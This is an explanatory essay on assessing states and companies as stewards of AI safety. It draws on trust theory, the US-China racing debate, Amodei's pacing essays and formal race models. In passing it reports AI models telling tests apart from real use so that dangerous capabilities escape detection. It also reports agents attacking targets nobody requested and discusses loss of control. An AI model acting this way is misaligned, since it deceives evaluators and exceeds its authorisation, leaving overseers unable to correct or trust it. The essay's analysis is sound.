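# How to assess whether a state or company is a trustworthy steward of AI safety

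## What it means to trust a state or company with AI safety

Artificial intelligence (AI) safety is the work of keeping AI systems from causing serious harm. A few companies build today's most capable general-purpose systems, known as frontier AI. A few governments have the legal power to restrain those companies, or the money to build such systems themselves. These companies and governments are stewards of AI safety because their decisions determine how much danger the systems pose to people who cannot manage that danger themselves.

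The steward makes safety decisions throughout a system's life. It decides whether to train a new model, which means running huge amounts of data through computers until the model acquires its skills, including some that nobody planned. It decides what to test for, and for how long, before anyone uses the model, and then whether to release it, to whom, and with which features switched off. It also decides how heavily to guard the weights, the file of numbers that holds everything the training produced, because a thief who copies that file can run the model without the owner's restrictions. Finally, it decides whether to pause when a test goes badly, and how much to disclose about all these decisions. A company makes these choices directly, while a government makes them for its own military and research systems and influences everyone else's through laws, licences, contracts and subsidies.

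Misuse is the deliberate use of a system to do harm, for instance to write malicious software or design a pathogen. An accident is harm that nobody intended, as when a system deletes the hospital records it was supposed to sort. Loss of control means that a system pursues goals its operators did not choose, and they can no longer correct it or shut it down. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) groups accidents and loss of control as "malfunctions" and adds a category of systemic risks, such as disruption to labour markets.

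*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts on 24 risks. The experts answered anonymously over three rounds in late 2025 and could revise their ratings after reading each other's reasons. Assuming that companies and governments carried on as they were, the panel gave 18 of the risks at least a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The average estimate was 21.5 per cent for AI systems with dangerous capabilities and 16.6 per cent for competition between developers or states. As Saeri and colleagues warn, these figures summarise beliefs. The scale is also rough, because it treats a million deaths as equivalent to a $100 billion loss.

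The panel in the same study judged developers and governments most responsible for dealing with the risks, and AI users and the general public most vulnerable to them. Saeri and colleagues call this a form of moral hazard. The steward's trustworthiness matters because the party that can prevent the harm is not the one that suffers most of it.

### Trust and trustworthiness

*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the party will do something that matters to you, whether or not you can monitor or control it. The point about monitoring fits the public's relationship with an AI developer well, since hardly anyone outside the organization can watch a training run. "Willingness" fits less well, because someone who has never used a chatbot is as vulnerable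 to an AI-assisted cyberattack as a paying customer, and neither was asked to accept that risk. People can still decide, as voters, customers, employees or legislators, how much checking and constraint to demand.

Trust is an attitude towards a party, while trustworthiness is a property of that party, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*. A trustworthy steward has the competence, motive and reliability to do what others count on it to do, whether or not anyone trusts it. The philosopher Onora O'Neill complains in *What makes a Good Auditor?* that public debate dwells on trust and hardly discusses trustworthiness. She cites a 2007 British poll in which 90 per cent of respondents said they generally trusted doctors to tell the truth and 18 per cent said the same of journalists. Such a poll measures respondents' attitudes but can't show which doctor to believe. People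 can misjudge trustworthiness, as when professional investors trusted the fraudster Bernard Madoff with billions and some parents mistrusted a sound measles vaccine. A survey that found high public trust in an AI company would therefore not show that the company was trustworthy.

In *Trust Trustworthiness Transparency*, O'Neill argues that people benefit from trusting corporations and other institutions that are trustworthy and refusing to trust the rest, and that it is foolish to aim simply for more trust. She also thinks people usually need to know whether a particular claim or commitment will hold, and seldom need an overall verdict on an institution. For example, a company may protect its model weights very well but still rush its releases, and a state may supervise private developers carefully but exempt its own army.

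Predictability and cooperation under threat also look like trustworthiness from outside. Mayer and colleagues give the example of a boss who always punishes whoever brings bad news. He is predictable, but nobody will risk telling him anything. A party that behaves well because it fears punishment from someone powerful may stop when the threat goes away. So a developer's good record under strict supervision is decent evidence that the supervision works, but much weaker evidence of how the developer would behave without it.

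### Ability, benevolence and integrity

Earlier researchers proposed between one and ten characteristics that make a party trustworthy, which Mayer and colleagues reduced to three. Ability is skill in a specific domain. Benevolence is the extent to which a party wants to do good to the person relying on it, apart from any profit in doing so. Integrity is adherence to principles that the relying person finds acceptable, which rules out a firm that consistently follows the principle of making money at any cost. Each characteristic comes in degrees and can vary independently of the others, and a perceived lack of any one can undermine trust.

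This model describes how one individual in a workplace perceives another, so applying it to institutions takes some care. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports wide agreement that trust in groups or governments makes sense only to the extent that it resembles trust between people. The resemblance is weakest for benevolence. A company of several thousand people has no single set of feelings towards the public, but an outsider can look at whether the public's safety affects how the company sets budgets, pay and launch dates.

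Each component can fail by itself, and the failures look quite different. For example, a developer might have good intentions and a spotless record of keeping its word, but lack the ability to test its models adequately. Its new model might show no skill at designing pathogens in testing but considerable skill after release. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more commonly distinguish test settings from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before deployment.

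A developer can test its models well and follow its published rules, yet still lack benevolence. Suppose its tests show that a model makes old water-treatment software much easier to attack. The developer's rules are reasonable but don't mention water systems, and the plants that still run this software are all in countries where it has no customers. It releases the model, understanding what the tests found and breaking none of its promises. This is a failure of benevolence, which matters most in cases the rules did not foresee. A government fails in the same way when it enforces its safety law faithfully at home but permits the export of systems that the law would forbid.

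People who care a great deal about AI safety can still fail to act with integrity. For example, a laboratory's founders might lose sleep over AI risk, employ the best evaluators in the field, and promise not to release any model until independent testers have finished with it. When a rival launches a model, the founders decide that the world is safer with themselves in the lead, and they release their own with the testing half done. They may be right about the lead, but anyone who relied on the promise now knows that the founders kept it only until it put them at a disadvantage.

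### Why incentives are easier to judge than sincerity

The founders in that last case were sincere, and sincerity is what company leaders and ministers most often offer as a reason to trust them. It is also what outsiders are least able to check. O'Neill explains that untrustworthy people have to hide their untrustworthiness, because a false commitment gains them nothing if everyone can see through it. A dishonest steward will therefore say much the same things as an honest one. Time does not help much either, because most people will never deal directly with an AI laboratory or a defence ministry. Mayer and colleagues propose that people at first judge a new partner mostly on integrity, through third parties and observed conduct, and learn about its benevolence only later, from dealing with it directly.

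Incentives are easier for outsiders to check than private feelings, because ownership documents, sales figures, procurement contracts, statutes and penalties are often on the public record. The political theorist Russell Hardin based his account of trust on incentives. In a passage from his *Trust and Trustworthiness* (2002) that InterPARES Trust reproduces, he says that I trust you when I think it is in your interest to take my interests seriously. You want our relationship to continue, and so "you encapsulate my interests in your own interests." For example, a shopkeeper who wants my business next year has a reason not to harm me today, even if he feels no warmth towards me.

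This encapsulated-interest account gives an AI developer only a limited reason to serve people's interests, because that reason depends on a relationship both sides want to keep. A developer works to please a subscriber who wants a helpful assistant because she can cancel. But she can't protect herself by cancelling if another customer uses the model to help start an epidemic, and people who never subscribed have nothing to cancel. The harm may also exceed what the developer can lose. A firm with $50 billion in assets can lose at most $50 billion, so it has no financial reason to prevent damage beyond that amount unless an insurer or a law gives it one.

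Philosophers raise a different objection, that Hardin has described reliability, whereas trustworthiness also requires the right motive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a sexist employer who treats the women on his staff reasonably well because he wants to keep them around as material for his fantasies. He meets Hardin's condition because he has an interest in the relationship, yet the women would hardly call him trustworthy if they knew his motive. Reliability alone would be worth a great deal to someone exposed to AI risk, but the objection still matters in practice. A steward that behaves well only while it benefits from doing so will change its behaviour when its incentives change, and in the water-treatment case there was no incentive at all.

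Scholars disagree about whether any of this works for governments. Hardin held that most citizens cannot trust a government in his sense because they know too little about its officials' interests. *Finding Trust in Government*, a philosophical paper, argues in reply that people can trust a government without being able to calculate a representative's interests. Möllering (2013), in *Trust without knowledge?*, grants that trust in government may be overrated but thinks Hardin overstated the case by calling it impossible or unnecessary. An assessor can avoid part of this dispute because, even without knowing what a minister wants, they can find out who can dismiss her, what her ministry gains from a faster AI programme, and whether a court can overrule the ministry.

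### Costly signals

Costly signals give outsiders some evidence about motive. These are acts that an untrustworthy actor would lose too much by imitating. Looking careful can bring a developer customers, recruits or lighter regulation. An act separates careful developers from careless ones when this reward is greater than the act's net cost to a careful developer but less than its net cost to a careless one. A press statement about the importance of safety costs almost nothing, so both kinds of developer issue one and readers can't use it to tell them apart.

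A delayed release can be better evidence of whether a developer is careful. Suppose a developer finds a fault in a finished model, and three months of repairs would cost $300 million in lost sales. A careful developer values the harm avoided at $250 million, so the delay has a net cost of $50 million. A careless developer values it at $20 million, so its net cost is $280 million. If looking careful is worth $100 million, only the careful developer will wait. If that reward rises to $300 million, both will wait, and observers can no longer use the delay to distinguish them. The public still benefits, because the reward leads both developers to make the repairs.

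Companies postpone launches for reasons other than safety, such as an unfinished product, a shortage of computing power or a lawyer's objection, and they can present any of these delays as responsible. It helps to know whether the model was otherwise ready, whether a rival gained ground in the meantime, and whether the developer kept using the model internally, where some of the dangers remain. Even a convincing delay is evidence about only one decision. As O'Neill remarks, examples of trustworthy action cannot show that someone is trustworthy in general.

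### Five questions for any steward

The components, incentives and signals can be turned into five questions that apply to both ministries and companies. The questions are about whether a steward would keep AI under control. How it would use the AI it did control depends on its political character and has to be assessed separately.

1. Can it see the danger? A developer needs tests that would catch a dangerous skill, and a route by which the bad result reaches whoever decides. A government needs technical staff and access to the models, or it will know only what the companies tell it. Waiting for certainty is its own kind of blindness: Bengio and colleagues observe that capabilities improve rapidly while evidence about risks emerges slowly.

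2. Can it stop? Somebody must have the authority to halt a training run or a release against the wishes of investors, generals or the sales department, and it is worth finding out whether that person has ever used it. Some steps also remove the option. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, neither it nor any government can call back the copies.

3. Does it gain by stopping? Here the thing to compare is what the decision-makers themselves lose by holding back (revenue, votes, a lead over a rival) with what they lose if the system does harm. A safety incentive is anything that tilts this comparison towards care. It has to reach the people who decide, since a fine that falls on shareholders in five years may not trouble an executive who plans to leave in two.

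4. Who makes it answer? An accountability mechanism lets someone demand an explanation and impose a consequence. O'Neill credits such mechanisms with two uses: they give the steward a reason to behave, and they give outsiders evidence. She warns that many achieve neither, and describes systems in which staff end up "watching the boxes and not the patient." A safety test with a fixed pass mark invites a developer to train for the test.

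5. Would the answers survive a change of leader or rival? A cautious chief executive can lose a boardroom fight, a cautious minister can lose an election, and a competitor can launch something stronger next week. An older edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses people who bind themselves in advance, by a public declaration or a contract, so that backing out will hurt. Companies and governments can do the same through charters, contracts and statutes, and also through the published policies on catastrophic risk that developers call safety frameworks. How tightly any of these binds depends on how many people would have to agree to undo it, how long that would take, and whether anyone outside would notice.

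## Political character and safety incentives as separate questions

Anyone judging a steward has to predict whether the AI it builds would stay under control, and what the steward would do with an AI it did control. Technical skill, safety incentives and the power to stop a project mostly affect the first question, while political character, meaning how an actor gains and uses power, mostly affects the second.

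A state or company can do well on political character and badly on safety incentives, or the reverse. A ruling party that jails its critics and wants above all to stay in power has a strong reason to keep AI under control, because a system that nobody can switch off would threaten its power. The party might then use the AI it controls to read every citizen's messages. In a liberal democracy, courts and voters might limit what the government did with a powerful system, but a company could still release one before anybody understood it.

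Assessing a company also requires both predictions. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, calling AI companies the "next tier of risk" after authoritarian governments. These companies run the data centres, know the most about how to use the models, and in some cases reach tens or hundreds of millions of people every day. A company could keep its model fully under control and still use it to manipulate those people.

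### The argument over Chinese and American AI

People often merge the two predictions when they compare China with the United States. One example is an April 2025 discussion on LessWrong, an online forum with a long-standing interest in AI risk. *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* (Tomás B., 2025) asked why anyone should expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could match people at most intellectual work, to be worse if built under the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) than under the US government. Tomás B., a citizen of neither country, accepted for the sake of argument that the AGI would serve the national interest of whichever power built it. That premise takes for granted that the builder would control the AGI, and leaves only how the builder would use it to argue about.

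Many of the replies were about how a country would use AGI. A commenter called sammyboiz thought the CCP was more likely than the US to share the wealth from AGI, because the gains from American productivity growth had gone to the very rich. Jackson Wagner answered that Xi Jinping, China's leader, opposes what he calls "welfarism", and that his government's treatment of Xinjiang, Tibet and Hong Kong was a bad sign. Another commenter, martinkunev, distrusted American claims to know what is good for everyone else and could not say which country's AGI would be better, "assuming somebody controls it."

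The top-rated reply, by Erich Grunewald, mixed the questions of control and use. On control, he argued that censorship and state control of the media would make the world less likely to hear about early accidents and reckless decisions in China, citing the suppression of information about the origins of COVID as a precedent. He also argued that the United States has more checks on power, including voters, courts, a free press and nonprofits. These might help with control by pushing an AI project towards responsible decisions, and they might also affect use by stopping somebody from seizing power with an early AGI.

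ProgramCrafter objected that leading laboratories publish little wherever they are, so the two countries are equally opaque. This is a fair point about what laboratories volunteer, but it is a weaker objection to the point about the press. A former employee can tell a reporter what a laboratory would rather keep quiet, and doing so carries much less personal risk in San Francisco than in Beijing.

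Wagner separated the two questions. He wrote that before asking what national leaders would do with an aligned superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people that pursues the goals its makers intended), one has to ask whether the country's laboratories are likely to produce one. He asked where China's equivalents were of the British and American government institutes for AI safety, and of independent organizations such as METR, which tests frontier models. He also asked which prominent Chinese scientists had warned in public that AI might cause human extinction, whether any Chinese laboratory had published a safety framework as detailed as those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic, and whether staff at any Chinese laboratory had resigned over safety.

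Mitchell Porter liked these questions because they are about the processes that produce Chinese AI. He answered from a May 2024 report in which Concordia AI, a Beijing-based organization, counted nearly 15 Chinese technical papers a month on frontier AI safety and identified 11 main research groups. Wagner's impression that China was racing ahead without much thought was therefore too strong. But a count of papers, Chinese or American, shows only that researchers are working on the problem, not whether a laboratory would delay a launch because of what they found.

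### A worked example

An example with invented probabilities makes the problem with merging the two questions easier to see. Suppose that two stewards, A and B, are each trying to build the first superintelligence.

A has a 0.5 chance of keeping its AI under control and, if it does, a 0.8 chance of using it well. B is more careful and less benign, with a 0.7 chance of control and a 0.5 chance of good use. A good outcome requires both, so the two numbers have to be multiplied:

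- If A arrives first: 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40
- If B arrives first: 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35

A is a slightly better winner, even though B would build AI more safely. Multiplying the numbers for control and use also fits a remark by JenniferRM, one of America's warmest defenders on the LessWrong thread, that if alignment is impossible, it doesn't matter which country builds the AI. If control is zero, the product is zero whatever the number for use.

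Now suppose that A has a 0.6 chance of arriving first if it works at a careful pace. It can raise that to 0.9 by racing, but it has to skip some testing, and its chance of control drops from 0.5 to 0.4. The chance of a good outcome is then:

- Careful pace: 0.6 × 0.40 + 0.4 × 0.35 = 0.38
- Racing: 0.9 × (0.4 × 0.8) + 0.1 × 0.35 ≈ 0.32

| Outcome | A is careful | A races |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled and used well | 38% | 32% |
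| Controlled and used badly | 20% | 11% |
| Control lost | 42% | 57% |

Racing nearly halves the chance that someone controls the AI and uses it badly, as its advocates want, but it raises the chance that nobody controls the AI by more. Racing would leave A better off only if A's chance of control while racing stayed above about 0.48, which allows a drop of only two percentage points.

The margin is that thin because B's victory, at 0.35, is not much worse than A's. Changing only B's chance of using AI well can reverse the advice. If that chance is 0.1 instead of 0.5, a careful pace gives 0.27 and racing gives about 0.30, so A should race. Racing becomes the better choice once B's chance of using AI well falls below about 0.23. Two people can therefore agree on every technical fact about AI safety and still disagree about racing, because one thinks B is a tyrant and the other thinks B is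 merely unpleasant. But even if B were certain to misuse its AI, on these numbers A should not race once its own chance of control falls below one in three.

The calculation also assumes that misuse and loss of control are equally bad, that whoever arrives first gets everything, and that B doesn't react when A speeds up. The last assumption makes racing look better than it is. If B speeds up too, A's chance of arriving first might fall back to 0.6 while its chance of keeping control stays at 0.4. If B's chance of keeping control then falls to 0.6, the chance of a good outcome is about 0.31, lower than if only A had raced. Formal models of races cover such reactions in much more detail.

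### The argument that the better actor must win

The case for racing is that somebody will build this technology anyway, so if the more decent actor slows down, a less decent one will build it first and the caution will protect nobody. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the American version of this argument through the technology industry. Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement in January 2025 telling President Trump that America must win "the AI War", and the investor Marc Andreessen made a similar argument in an essay against safety regulation. Anthropic, which supports regulation, also holds that democracies must lead in AI because whoever leads can shape the rules that govern it.

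As the example showed, this argument is sound if the rival would use AI very badly, racing reduces control only slightly, and the rival is close enough that a slower pace would let it win. Grunewald doubted that people often face so stark a choice. More likely, America gets AGI first either way, and the choice is between China following 6 to 12 months later and China following 3 to 6 months later. Slowing down then shortens the lead by some months, and the advocate of racing has to explain how much those months matter.

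In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks for the same explanation. The United States could have the model that solves the hardest mathematics problems while China has AI in more factories, vehicles and hospitals, and a higher benchmark score doesn't give a country the capacity to build drones. He agrees that America shouldn't simply stop while China continues. But he warns that an overwhelming American lead could make Beijing think it was running out of time to act, and he cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics on the possibility that China would move against Taiwan or disrupt the American AI effort before the lead became permanent. The worked example leaves out the possibility that the race itself starts a war, and including it would make racing less attractive.

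Which actor is better also depends on who is judging. Afterimage, another commenter on the thread who was neither American nor Chinese, expected both governments to take over their countries' AI projects as these became powerful. This commenter imagined the decisions Trump and Xi would make and gave America "the edge", but struggled to see a good outcome for everyone else under either man. Anyone who shares that view should see less difference than an American official would between how likely A and B are to use AI well, which weakens the case for taking risks so that A can win.

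### What safety costs in speed

Scott Alexander's 2025 Astral Codex Ten essay *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that the care required by the safety bills then under discussion would barely slow a steward down. The bills would require the largest developers to publish safety policies, test whether their models can do things like hack infrastructure or create biological weapons, report dangerous results to the government, and not retaliate against whistleblowers.

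Alexander guessed that the testing would cost a developer $25 million, at most about 0.1 per cent of the $25 billion to $75 billion cost of training a next-generation model. People at AI laboratories told him that complexity, staff and delay would cost more than the tests themselves, and suggested a total of 1 per cent of training costs. He allowed perhaps another 1 per cent for later demands, such as outside audits. By his count, America had ten times China's computing power, so it could train a model ten times bigger than China's best, and the rules would reduce this to about 9.8 times. Selling China advanced chips would reduce the American advantage far more. He cites calculations by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that one proposed relaxation of export rules would cut it to about two to one.

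The published reply, Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, accepts most of these points but rejects the method of measurement. Safety work is never neatly separate from the rest of an organization, because people have to wait for approvals and argue over what a rule means. Facebook's legal department has about 2,000 of the company's 80,000 staff, or 2.5 per cent, but according to Strange Loop Canon the strain it puts on the business is far greater than its share of staff.

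The Facebook example is weaker than it looks, because the reply doesn't measure the strain and concedes that Facebook presumably finds the delay worthwhile. Alexander's 1 per cent was also supposed to include delay, but that figure is a guess from unnamed people, and a bad guess about delay would matter. He equates a tenfold advantage in computing power with a lead of one to two years. If the lead shrinks in proportion to the logarithm of that advantage, a 2 per cent cost shortens it by only three to six days. A rule that delayed each new model by three months would use up between an eighth and a quarter of the lead. It would therefore be useful to know how many weeks any safety rule adds, but neither essay has data on that.

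They also disagree about how hard China is trying. Alexander thinks its leaders don't really believe in superintelligence and are content to stay a year or two behind while they apply AI in industry. Strange Loop Canon calls this belief an "unstable parameter" because the CCP has often redirected money quickly towards a new priority, and Liang Wenfeng, who runs the Chinese developer DeepSeek, already believes in superintelligence. If the first superintelligence decides the outcome and the rivals are close, every month matters. Alexander anticipates this argument and says safety rules might even help America, because the security measures that contain a dangerous AI also keep out spies, and because visible American caution could strengthen the Chinese officials who also want caution.

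### Amodei's position in 2026

A year later, the head of a leading developer asked for much more than a 1 per cent cost. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly. He argued that AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and he pointed to an incident in July in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside every frontier company, that companies in democracies agree on standards and on limits to the rate of progress, and that democratic governments then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He thought even "an extra year or two" would greatly reduce the danger if developers spent it on alignment.

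Bauschard reports that Amodei thinks democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over projects linked to the CCP. If that lead is the one to two years that Alexander estimated, the extra time Amodei hopes for would use up all of it, unless China also slowed down or export controls held it back. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, notes that Amodei's essay also asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment. Amodei's company competes with the Chinese developers that would be denied this technology.

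Amodei gives both predictions as his reason for fearing a Chinese lead, in a sentence that Bauschard quotes. He says that Chinese projects will run alignment risks that American companies are "carefully preventing", and that even if they avoid those risks, China could dominate democracies militarily. The claim about alignment is hard to reconcile with the rest of the essay, where Amodei says that incidents like OpenAI's, though less severe, have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. This doesn't weaken the claim about domination, which doesn't depend on American companies being careful. Bauschard complains that Amodei forgets his own fears about uncontrollable AI as soon as he turns to China. That is a little unfair, since the words "even if" acknowledge the alignment risks, but Bauschard is right that an American lead protects nobody if the Americans lose control of the AI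 they built.

The lead may also be less fragile than the plan implies. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* points out that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too. Chinese developers would have worse algorithms to steal and weaker American models for distillation, which means training one model on another's output. On this view, B's speed depends partly on A's, and A loses less by being careful than the worked example suggests.

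In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" for three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes that safe AI is possible. The blogger Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, pointed out that the first reason applies only to a pause that leaves China out. He wants Amodei to say whether he would support one that included every relevant party. This is a good question for anyone who gives a rival as the reason for not slowing down, because a "no" would show that the rival wasn't the deciding reason.

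### Where the two questions meet

Political character and safety incentives are separate questions, but problems with both can have some of the same causes, most clearly secrecy. A secret programme hides failed tests from outside researchers who might have spotted the fault, and hides abuses from people who might have objected. A company that makes departing employees sign away their right to speak does the same on a smaller scale.

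Power without checks also affects both, though its effect on control is harder to predict. JenniferRM thinks Xi can veto any Chinese project, and that people there submit to his wishes before he expresses them. A leader with that much power could quickly halt a dangerous training run, which would be much harder for an American president facing several private companies. But he has to hear about the danger first, and a boss who punishes whoever brings bad news, like the one in Mayer and colleagues' example, will be the last to hear it. If he does hear and decides to go ahead, nobody can overrule him or stop him from using the finished system against his opponents.

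A commenter called sanyer argued that if a group in a democracy controlled a superintelligence, it would gain a decisive advantage over everyone else in the country, which would undermine the country's democratic checks and balances. It also matters which group gains control. JenniferRM expected the culture of private researchers and engineers to shape American AI, while Afterimage expected the government to take it over. An assessor who thinks America would probably use superintelligence well because of its courts and elections needs to check that these would still constrain whoever controlled it.

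Racing can weaken these checks before the system exists. In the worked example, A's chance of good use stayed at 0.8 while it raced. If A races by moving the work into a secret programme with fewer people entitled to object, that chance might fall to 0.7, and the chance of a good outcome would drop from 0.32 to 0.29.

The same fact about a steward can therefore be relevant to both predictions, but it needs a separate argument for each. If a government jails journalists, that is direct evidence about how it would use a powerful AI. It is evidence about whether the government could keep the AI under control only to the extent that accidents in that country go unreported and so uncorrected. The history of reactors, epidemics and other hazards can help test whether they do.

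## Models and simulations of competitive pressure

The worked example of stewards A and B assumed that racing would lower A's chance of keeping control from 0.5 to 0.4. It didn't explain why A would accept that loss, or how much more risk A might accept if B were closer behind. Formal models of races address both questions. The modeller writes down what each competitor wants and knows, then looks for a Nash equilibrium, which is a set of choices in which no competitor could do better by changing only its own choice.

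### Racing to the Precipice

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) built a simple model that later researchers have extended. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. The model assigns each team a random capability, c, between 0 and a maximum, µ. Each team then chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s. The team with the highest score builds the AI, and the others never finish theirs.

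The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works without a disaster. If the winner chose 0.7, there is a 30 per cent chance of disaster, however careful the losers were.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team values its own safe win at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's safe win at 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much the team dislikes that outcome. Enmity ranges from 0, where the team doesn't care who wins safely, to 1, where it thinks a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster. The model excludes teams that would prefer a disaster to a rival's safe win.

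µ measures how much capability matters compared with skipping precautions. If µ is 10, a team that drops all its precautions gains one point in a contest where capabilities vary by ten, so it has little reason to drop them. If µ is close to zero, the teams differ in almost nothing but their precautions, and in equilibrium they take hardly any.

### How a lead affects safety

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by d. The leader wants to be as safe as it can, but every precaution it takes lets the other team get closer.

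If the leader chooses safety level s, the laggard can win only by choosing a level below s − d. Its expected payoff from winning is therefore just under s − d. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is s × (1 − e). It has no reason to overtake as long as

s × (1 − e) ≥ s − d

which simplifies to s ≤ d/e. The leader chooses the highest safety level that meets this condition, so its safety level is the smaller of 1 and d/e. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula. If enmity is zero, the laggard never gains by overtaking, and the leader can be completely safe.

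For a lead of 0.2, the formula gives:

| Enmity | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster | Laggard's payoff if it just overtakes | Laggard's payoff if it stays behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 50% | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0% | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The last two columns match because the leader takes as many precautions as it can without making it worthwhile for the laggard to overtake.

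The leader's capability and lead are the same in every row, but its behavior ranges from perfectly safe to reckless. The derivation uses only the laggard's enmity, so a leader may cut its precautions because its rival would hate to lose, even if the leader feels no hostility. The size of the lead matters just as much. With enmity at 0.4, a lead of 0.1 gives a safety level of only 0.25, while a lead of 0.4 allows complete safety.

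A steward's record is a weaker guide to its future behavior when its competitive position changes. If a company tested its models thoroughly while it was far ahead, that is little evidence of what it will do when a rival catches up. Some developers' safety policies explicitly allow for competitive pressure, with clauses that let them relax a promise if competitors don't make the same one.

### What the teams know, and how many there are

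Armstrong and colleagues compare three situations. With no information, teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own. With private information, each team knows only its own. With public information, every team knows everyone's, as in the example above.

With no information, all n teams choose the same safety level, s, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, x, its chance of winning rises by x/µ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. But there is a 1/n chance that it would have won anyway, and in that case it has added x to the chance of disaster. The expected gain equals the expected loss when s = µ/(e × n), with a maximum of 1. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research in 2013 was close to this situation, because organizations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build.

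With private information, a team's safety level rises with its own capability. A weak team gambles because it probably can't win otherwise, while a strong team can afford precautions. With µ set at 1, the formulas for all three situations give these chances of disaster:

| Information | Two teams, enmity 1 | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Five teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
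| None | 50% | 0% | 80% | 60% |
| Private | 67% | 56% | 83% | 72% |
| Public | 67% | 42% | 83% | 67% |

Having no information is always safest in this model. Whether private or public information is safer depends on enmity and µ. At an enmity of 0.5, public information is safer in this table, because a team that can see it is far behind gives up. When µ is large, private information is much safer. With two teams, full enmity and µ at 5, the chance of disaster is about 5 per cent with private information and 19 per cent with public. This is because disaster is likely under private information only when every team is weak, which is rare when µ is large, while under public information it is likely whenever the two best teams are close.

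Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous. With public information, the average gap between the best two teams falls from a third of µ with two teams to a sixth with five, so the leader can take fewer precautions without losing its lead. The exception is when information is private and µ is large. With enmity at 0.5 and µ at 5, the chance of disaster falls from 3 per cent with two teams to about 1.3 per cent with five, because the best of five teams is seldom weak enough to take large risks. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that persuading teams to merge usually helps.

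### When the leader can still lose

In *Racing to the Precipice*, the team with the higher score always wins, however small its advantage, whereas real research depends partly on luck. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) lets the lower-scoring team win sometimes. The higher-scoring team wins with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−m × its advantage in score)), where m is the decisiveness of the race. An advantage of 0.2 gives it a 55 per cent chance of winning when m is 1, 73 per cent when m is 5, and 98 per cent when m is 20.

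A more decisive race is usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety raises the chance of winning by more. Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, so it was unclear how much extra effort would help. American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing key results. By 1942 the American government could forecast how long a bomb would take, and it spent far more money on building one.

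Decisiveness also changes how information affects safety. If states can see each other's capabilities, they may find that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and abandon precautions. In the main simulation, where enmity is 0.9, public information is safer than private information when decisiveness (m) is below 6 and more dangerous when it is above 6. To predict whether publishing test results will make a race safer, an assessor therefore has to judge how much a small lead is worth.

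The historical evidence for this is thin. In 1957 the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States built its own quickly. Emery-Xu and colleagues read this as a state taking risks because it couldn't see its rival's true strength. By 1961 the Americans had learned they had 40 such missiles to the Soviets' 4, yet they had more than 1,000 by 1965. The model may explain the hurry before 1961, but not the much larger build-up afterwards. Emery-Xu and colleagues also chose their cases to illustrate the model, so the cases don't test it.

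One extension of the model fits AI companies better than the original does, because companies release systems whether or not they are winning. When the loser can also cause a disaster, each side gets less of the benefit of its own precautions, so it takes fewer. If winner and loser contribute equally to the risk, equilibrium safety in the no-information case with enmity at 0.9 is 55 per cent of its level in the original model, provided that neither side was at maximum safety in that model.

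Emery-Xu and colleagues also include regime type. They assume that democracies lose more from a disaster than autocracies do, partly because democracies tend to take more care to avoid casualties in war. In their model, a race is therefore more dangerous when autocracies take part, and a democracy takes fewer precautions against an autocratic rival than against another democracy. The second result shows how a careless competitor can make a careful one less careful. But neither result is evidence that democracies are safer, since the model assumes that they care more about disasters. If an autocrat feared losing power after an accident more than an elected leader feared losing office, the autocracy would be the more careful competitor under the same equations.

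### Catching up and waiting

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, models a race in which competitors can also wait until they have learned how to make the technology safer. If rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard isn't very capable, the laggard doesn't use the risky technology unless it catches up. If rivals are very hostile and the laggard is fairly capable, it uses the technology while it is still behind, and the danger falls if it catches up.

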